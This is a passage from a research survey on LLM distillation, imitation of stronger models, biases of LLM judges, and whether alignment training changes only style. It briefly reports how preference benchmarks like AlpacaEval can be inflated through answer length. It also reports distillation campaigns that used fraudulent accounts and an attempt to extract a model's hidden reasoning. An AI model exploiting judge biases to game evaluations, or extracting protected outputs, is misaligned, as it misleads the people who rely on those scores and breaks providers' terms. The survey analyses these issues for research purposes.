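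On-policy distillation generally needs a teacher whose weights are available, because the teacher must assign probabilities to text the student generated. It is also simplest when the teacher and student use the same tokenizer, as models from one family usually do.

By June 2026, *Finding the Evidence* (2026) called this the dominant way to teach small models to reason. Much of the year's research tried to improve how the scores are used. *Finding the Evidence* argues that the important tokens are those where the student's choice of reasoning path is uncertain and those that carry the facts supporting the choice, so it computes the loss only on these two groups. *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026) addresses extreme scores. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a billion, the score is −20, and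 a few such tokens can dominate an update. The method rescales the scores within each batch.

The teacher can also be the student model itself, given more information. In *SeOPD* (2026), a model first answers a question without a reasoning trace. It then writes a trace for the same question in its thinking mode and, with that trace in view, assigns probabilities to the tokens of the first answer. The model is then trained to match these probabilities without seeing the trace. This is similar to Orca 2's prompt erasing, in which the student learned from a teacher that had detailed instructions the student never saw.

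*Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies on-policy distillation earlier, in mid-training, before a model is trained to act as an assistant. The student reads up to 1,024 tokens of an ordinary document and generates up to 512 more. At each position, the teacher scores the student's 16 most likely tokens. Because no program has to check an answer, the method can use any text, including text that contains no question.

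## What a model gains by imitating a stronger one

The strongest models of 2023 returned only text, which ruled out on-policy distillation, so developers who wanted to learn from ChatGPT had to imitate it from its answers alone. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested and mostly rejected the impression, left by Alpaca and Vicuna, that a few hundred dollars could bring a small LLaMA model close to OpenAI's models.

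### The Berkeley experiments

The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two LLaMA models (7 billion and 13 billion). Their main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an earlier comparison with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord channels. They trained on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The requests were more varied than those in a similar-sized sample of Super-NaturalInstructions. On average, a request's closest match elsewhere in the dataset had a BLEU score, a measure of word overlap, of 8%, compared with 61% in the Super-NaturalInstructions sample.

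Seventy-one crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. The researchers left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers.

The benchmark results were very different. Training on ShareGPT-Mix left accuracy flat or lowered it on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, and adding more of this data did not help. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the base model.

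They also tried imitating ChatGPT on a single task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs similar to ten from the validation set of Natural Questions. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the targeted data closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT. It probably taught the model few new facts, since 6,000 trivia questions can cover few of the answers in the test. The benchmark accepts only an exact match with a short reference answer. The answers in the targeted data were a few words long, while ShareGPT conversations teach a model to write paragraphs. The form of the answers may therefore explain some of the rise with targeted data and some of the fall with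 ShareGPT data. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

To explain why people liked the imitation models, the researchers measured style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the untuned LLaMA's answer also contained one 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, this rose to 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 99% after only 20 million tokens. In one example, a user asks how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. The imitation model's answer has an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but its content is completely wrong.

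### The case against imitation

The paper's argument has five premises:

1. Crowd workers and GPT-4 rate imitation models as competitive with ChatGPT.
2. On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, those models do no better than their base models, unless the training data closely resembles the test.
3. The ratings therefore mostly reflect style, because checking accuracy takes expertise or time that raters do not have.
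4. More imitation data does not narrow the gap in ability, but a larger base model does.
5. Knowledge and abilities come mainly from pretraining, and imitation data is too small to add much. The largest set in the experiments had about one token for every 6,700 in LLaMA's pretraining.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would require either a better base model or an enormous, more varied and more accurate imitation dataset, and that developers should improve the base model. Their conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because they think imitation works well for a developer who already has a strong base model and wants to avoid paying people to write training answers. A company whose only advantage is its fine-tuning data is therefore easy to copy.

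The paper also cites a warning from John Schulman, then at OpenAI, that if a teacher's answers contain facts the student does not know, training on them may teach the student to guess. The paper's experiments did not test this directly.

The researchers named several weaknesses in their evidence. ChatGPT might have seen the benchmark questions during training, which would exaggerate the gap. They had also used the teacher only to write answers, although it could have supplied preference judgements too, and had collected those answers using simple methods.

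### Evidence from other datasets

A few weeks later, *How Far Can Camels Go?* reported a broader experiment by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on twelve instruction datasets. The table shows results for eight of these and for a mixture of seven datasets. TyDiQA tests reading in eleven languages. In the HumanEval column, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts passes. The win rate is against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge.

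| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDiQA | HumanEval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | not tested |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| FLAN V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Reasoning steps written by people | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
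| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Alpaca, answers from GPT-4 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

No dataset was best on every measure. FLAN V2 gave the highest MMLU score but the lowest win rate. Reasoning steps written by people nearly tripled the GSM8K score. Super-NaturalInstructions, whose answers average only 39 tokens, reduced the BIG-Bench Hard score to almost zero, probably because it taught the model to answer without working through the problem. Self-Instruct's data, which had helped GPT-3, lowered all five of LLaMA's benchmark scores. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the data, which came from a weaker model than the other synthetic sets did.

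The mixture had the highest average score, although it led on only two of the six tests. The researchers called the models they trained on it Tülu. On average, the best model on each test reached 87% of ChatGPT's score, and the 65-billion-parameter Tülu scored below ChatGPT on most tests.

These results contradict the premise that broad imitation leaves benchmark scores unchanged. Training on ShareGPT conversations, the largest part of the Berkeley dataset, improved four of the five scores for the same 13-billion-parameter model. The findings differ partly because the Berkeley group put five solved questions before each MMLU question, while the Tülu group put none. The lack of examples handicaps a base model that has never learned to answer questions directly.

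That cannot be the whole explanation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also used five solved questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) and found that MMLU scores rose with the amount of ShareGPT data. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. MT-Bench is their own test.

| ShareGPT data | Training tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.2 | 2.74 |
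| 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| A larger part | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| All | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

GPT-4 gave the model the same MT-Bench score after training on 3,000 conversations as after training on the whole dataset, which supports the Berkeley group's claim that judges respond mostly to style. But the MMLU score kept rising, which contradicts the group's claim that more imitation data does not help. It is unclear why the Berkeley group saw no such rise, since its largest dataset was nearly as big as the 184-million-token one. Some of the MMLU improvement may come from practice at answering questions rather than from new knowledge.

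The Tülu group's results supported the premise about base models. The Berkeley group had compared models of different sizes, but the Tülu group fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture. Average scores rose with the number of pretraining tokens, from 22.2 for OPT to 26.2 for Pythia, 38.3 for LLaMA and 45.7 for Llama 2. The mixture added less to stronger base models. It raised the MMLU score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA by 13.3 points, but it raised the 65-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.5 and lowered that model's BIG-Bench Hard score by 3.7.

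Orca was a more serious challenge because it did far better than Vicuna on reasoning tests. It used the same base model as the Berkeley group's best imitation model, but it learned from answers that included explanations. So imitation can improve reasoning when the training answers include the reasoning. But Orca was trained on about six million answers, which fits the conclusion that broad imitation needs a great deal of data.

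Results from later reasoning models also weakened that conclusion, at least for mathematics. The s1 model improved greatly on competition problems after training on only a thousand reasoning traces from Gemini. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model, trained on R1's outputs, beat its base model no matter how many attempts each had, which is evidence against the view that fine-tuning only extracts what a model already knows. R1's weights are public, so this was not strictly imitation, but the student learned from text alone, as an imitator would.

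The Berkeley paper's claims about facts and base models still hold. Millions of GPT-4 examples did not help Orca 3 with GPQA's science questions, and LIMO's data helped an older Qwen model with weaker pretraining far less than a newer one. A likely reason is that methods carry over to new problems better than facts do. A student model that has seen many solutions with a checking step can check its work on a new problem, but it cannot infer one chemical's boiling point from another's.

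### How the choice of judge shaped the debate

Claims that imitation models had caught up with ChatGPT relied largely on three evaluations, all of which measure preferences. AlpacaEval's judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, originally text-davinci-003 and later GPT-4 Turbo. MT-Bench covers eight categories of request, and every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

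The third is Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. On its Elo scale, a model rated d points higher than another should win a share of votes equal to

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements against those of 58 people, most of them graduate students. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. When two models were close in quality, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70%.

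They also found several biases:

- **Order.** When the researchers swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model only 24%. A common remedy is to ask twice and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both positions.
- **Length.** The researchers took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
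- **Mathematics.** GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions in 14 of 20 trials, including to problems that it could solve by itself. Giving it a reference answer to compare with reduced this to 3.

GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers, but the data were too limited to be sure.

Crude padding did little to raise GPT-4's ratings, but GPT-4 still tended to rate longer answers higher. In the Tülu experiments, a model's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in its answers. GPT-4 rated the 7-billion-parameter Tülu above a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data, but human experts found more of the larger model's answers acceptable.

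Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easy the original score was to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo, compared with its own ordinary answers, had a win rate of 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

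P(judge prefers m to b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x )

Here m is the model under test and b is the baseline. The θ terms represent the two models' general quality, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of instruction x, which may affect the two models differently. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less.

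Setting Δ to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions gives the corrected win rate. If two models are equally good, φ is 1, and the tested model's answers are one standard deviation longer, then tanh(1) is 0.76 and the judge prefers the longer answer 68% of the time. Without the length term, the win rate is 50%.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel AI originally had a win rate of 34.9%, more than twice the 15.8% of GPT-4's June 2023 version, but its answers were also more than twice as long. After the correction, the Snorkel model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%, which moved GPT-4 up 20 places in the rankings and the Snorkel model down 8. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained with preference methods lost the most, which would make sense if their developers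 had been optimising for AlpacaEval.

The correction also raised the rank correlation with Arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, although an improvement of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). However, a longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information, and the formula removes some of that advantage too.

A judge model may agree with Arena voters without being able to recognise a correct answer, because voters may be just as easy to impress. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests this ability with pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. GPT-4o, instructed to write its own answer before judging, chose correctly 56.6% of the time overall, where guessing would give 50%. Preference scores are therefore weak evidence that an imitation model has acquired its teacher's abilities. Benchmarks with checkable answers provide better evidence, which is much stronger for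 the later reasoning models than for the chatbots of early 2023.

### Permission to train on outputs

OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to develop competitors applies to its customers. But much early imitation data came from conversations that users had posted publicly, so the people who trained on it may never have used OpenAI's service to collect it or accepted the company's terms.

Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 similarly prohibited using the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model, except Llama itself and models derived from it. Llama 3.1's licence dropped the prohibition in July 2024, allowing developers to train other models on Llama's outputs as long as the name of any such model they released began with "Llama".

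The dispute became international in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers of their R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web data used to train R1's base model could have included text generated by those models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the figure is right, the three companies collected well over twice as many examples as Orca used. Anthropic calls distillation a generally legitimate method but objects to competitors using it in breach of Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions.

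Anthropic also argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In early experiments, however, imitation reduced toxic language. The Berkeley imitation models became less toxic with more data, and in the Tülu experiments, training on ShareGPT cut the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's rate of toxic text from 82.6% to 2.5%, below ChatGPT's 27.7%. But ShareGPT contains refusals for a student to copy, and a dataset of coding and reasoning tasks would contain few.

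In July 2026, the Trump administration joined the dispute by accusing Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers said the claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). Beijing then accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

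On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They say distillation is the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). They allege, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

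Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out after R1's release in January 2025, so the list makes sense only if it covers later updates. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, one of the open-weight models that OpenAI released under Apache 2.0, according to Lambert. That licence does not prohibit training on a model's outputs.

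The advisory imposes no penalties. It recommends that American companies look for unusual accounts and patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A company that altered its answers would also give worse ones to any legitimate customer it suspected by mistake. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common, neutral practice, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

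Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, beginning in July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Such reasoning is valuable training data, as Orca and the models distilled from R1 showed. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

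Even if all the accusations are true, they do not show how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, the disclosures also do not quantify distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. Measuring the gain would require training the same base model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies could do.

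## Does alignment training only change style?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis without defining "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Researchers have since tested at least four different claims under that name:

- A suitable prompt can make a base model behave like an assistant without any training.
- A small amount of fine-tuning data is enough.
- Fine-tuning needs to change only a few parameters.
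- Fine-tuning adds no new knowledge.

### Which tokens change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of alignment training token by token. They had an aligned model, such as Llama 2 chat, answer a question by always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and partial answer and recorded where it ranked the aligned model's choice. They called a position unshifted if that choice ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

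Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and about 8% were shifted. The paper reports a slightly lower shifted share, 5% to 7%, for three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Common shifted tokens included "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To", along with greetings, apologies and safety warnings. In an answer about dogs, the name of the breed and its size were at unshifted positions. The shifts were concentrated at the start of answers. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

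Lin and colleagues considered this direct support for the hypothesis. However, the base model is given the aligned model's text at every position, so the test shows that it can continue a good answer, not that it would have started one or kept it good without that text. A small share of tokens can also have a large effect, since 8% of a 250-token answer is 20 tokens, and any of them can change what follows.

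*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested how much such tokens matter by swapping them between the Qwen2.5-32B base model and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The base model's next-token probabilities were almost the same as the trained version's at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Yet when the base model wrote the solutions and a trained version supplied a small fraction of the tokens, accuracy gradually rose to the trained version's level. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained version's solutions lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

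Reinforcement learning changed the model's output at only a few token positions, far fewer than supervised fine-tuning of the same base model did. Most of the tokens it favoured were already among the base model's likely candidates, so the training seems to have improved the model's choices among continuations it already considered. This fits the view that the ability came from pretraining, but the result also shows that changing a few tokens can change much more than style.

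Li and colleagues used Lin's method to compare reasoning models. The disagreement did not fade over a long answer, so they concluded that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

### Prompting without training

If base models mostly lack an assistant's style, a prompt might supply it. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token prompt before every question. The prompt consists of general instructions for an assistant and three worked examples. The example questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open by engaging with the question, list numbered points where appropriate, and end with a friendly summary. In the answer about the friend, the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

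Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 prompts, 200 of them designed to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
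| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, a fixed prompt called URIAL did better than the developers' tuning. In one case, tuning apparently damaged the model's knowledge. Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook had changed its company name, while Mistral's instruct model said it had not. But several of the six criteria reward presentation, which the prompt was written to improve. Lin and colleagues noted that open models remained weak at code and mathematics with or without URIAL, and did not recommend it as a general replacement for training.

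In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave them access to. They used MT-Bench, and the table gives separate scores for first answers and follow-ups.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
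|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat tuning only on first answers from Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, two models that Lin and colleagues had also tested. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the tuned model's first answers improved by 1.59 points and the prompted model's by only 0.10. If a short prompt could bring out everything a base model had learned, the prompted model's answers should have improved more, because Llama 3's base model was much better. But Meta's post-training also improved between releases, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from ability that the prompt failed to bring out.

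The follow-up scores are easier to explain because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below its instruct version's 7.73.

URIAL's success was partly due to how tokens were chosen. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, a later version of the Mistral 7B base model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse at other settings, while the instruct model scored about the same at all of them because tuning had made good answers likely enough.

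Adding more high-quality examples to the prompt helped, but the gains stopped after 10 to 30. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples, from 3 to 4,000. With high-quality data, the two methods scored nearly the same on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. For single questions, fine-tuning on a small instruction dataset therefore achieves little more than prompting. The larger gap between prompted models and released instruct models must come mostly from the rest of the developers' post-training.

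### How much data is enough

LIMA's thousand examples were enough to win many comparisons judged by preference. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy instead. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, code, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. The scores followed a power law,

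P = a D^(1/b)

where P is the score in per cent and D is the number of examples. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, the size of the full training set. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.09. The curve would pass 100% at roughly 280,000 examples, so it can describe only a limited range.

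A larger b means a flatter curve. For code, the same model had a b of 23.4, so doubling the data raised the score by only about 3%. The claim that a little data is enough therefore holds better for some skills than for others.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers to find out what the extra mathematics examples taught. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept decreasing as the number of examples grew to the full training set.

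They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, using the prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. A model can evidently have a much higher win rate than one that is about three times as accurate.

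Higher scores can reflect greater reliability rather than a new ability, and Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught the models to apply reasoning they already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) centres on the distinction between making behaviour a model can already produce more likely and expanding what it can produce. The type of training does not determine which happens. Good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more likely.

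The amount of data needed also depends on what the base model has already learned, as s1 and LIMO showed for mathematics.

### How many parameters must change

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked how much of alignment training a change to the last layer alone could reproduce. A language model's earlier layers turn the text so far into a vector h, and the output layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers kept the earlier layers of the Llama 2 base model fixed and trained only a correction ΔW, so that the scores became

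(W + ΔW) h

They trained ΔW by distillation to match the token probabilities of Llama 2 chat. Since h does not change, the new layer can alter which words are more likely in a given state but not how the model processes the text. They called whatever this layer could learn "superficial knowledge". The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

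| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7B (%) | GSM8K, 13B (%) | TruthfulQA, 7B (%) | TruthfulQA, 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9 | 17.7 | 41 | 50 |
| Tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| New output layer only | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Llama 2 chat | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

The new output layer achieved 53% of the chat model's improvement on GSM8K at the smaller model size and 62% at the larger. It achieved all of the improvement on tests of toxic and unsafe answers, which fits other evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

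One GSM8K problem shows what the new output layer could and could not do. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. Llama 2 chat gave the correct total, $694. The base model's first choice for the leading digit at that point was also 8. In the token comparison, this difference counts as one changed token, even though it determines whether the answer is right.

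Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is mostly superficial, and that the rest involves reasoning and the use of context. Their boundary between the two is debatable, though. By their definition, setting out a calculation in steps is style, yet it greatly improved accuracy. The output layer is also large, with 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B, or about 131 million parameters.

Far smaller changes can have a large effect if they reach the earlier layers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank LoRA's corrections until almost nothing was left to train. Their method changes a weight matrix W to

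W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its most important directions. The matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a demonstration doesn't show the model which details matter, so supervised training must store useful and useless ones alike. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but all of that information is about whether the attempt succeeded.

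Some of the 15-point gain may reflect the test conditions, since another table in the paper gives the model 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after. The results on harder benchmarks are more convincing. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 when training changed 13 parameters and to 55.2 when it could change all 7.6 billion, so training 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the full gain. But the starting model had already been through Alibaba's post-training, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The result shows how few parameters were needed to improve an already prepared model, but it is weaker evidence about turning a base model into an assistant.

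### Whether fine-tuning adds knowledge

John Schulman had warned that training a model on facts it has not already learned may teach it to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They first checked which facts the model could already produce. They prompted it with each question using ten different sets of four worked examples, and for each set recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, and sorted known facts into three levels by how reliably the model produced them.

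They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy fell on other questions, whose answers did not appear in the training data. A linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 k − 8.3 u

Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same for unknown examples. If half of the training examples are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. Accuracy falls to 36.4% once it has learned them all.

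The harm appeared late in training. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at its best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, but 25.8% after 50 passes. Over the same period, its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage.

Gekhman and colleagues see their results as support for the hypothesis's claim that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining. But the results count against its claim that fine-tuning teaches only style. Training on facts the model knew less reliably gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training on the facts it knew best. Both sets had the same format, so the choice of facts affected how well the model could use what it already knew. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, since the model eventually learned every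 unknown fact in its training set.

The experiment used one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

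The experiments also separated learning the task from learning the facts. When training could change only the attention layers, the model learned to answer questions but picked up just 1% of the new facts, and it forgot very little. A second method added a penalty for moving away from the probabilities the model had given after one pass through the known facts. The model then learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty and lost only about two points on the old ones.

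Kaplan and colleagues doubt Schulman's suggestion that the main cause is a learned habit of guessing. They trained the model on invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and about places identified only by random codes. Facts about the named places caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts. Facts about the coded places caused almost none, even with a million of them, although they also trained the model to give answers it had no basis for. New facts seem to do harm by overwriting similar ones. Training on 15,000 Alpaca examples did less damage. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the best level in any of the runs, but only 2.6 points below the base model's.

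Fine-tuning can also help a model use new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote questions that required combining an event with another fact. One asked for the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. After training on the events, the base model answered 37% of the questions correctly, while a copy first trained to do such reasoning with older facts answered 55%. When the event was in the prompt, the scores were 34% and 71%. The reasoning training contained none of the news, so it must have improved how the model handles information, which is hard to call a change in style.

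### The shortest program that does the task

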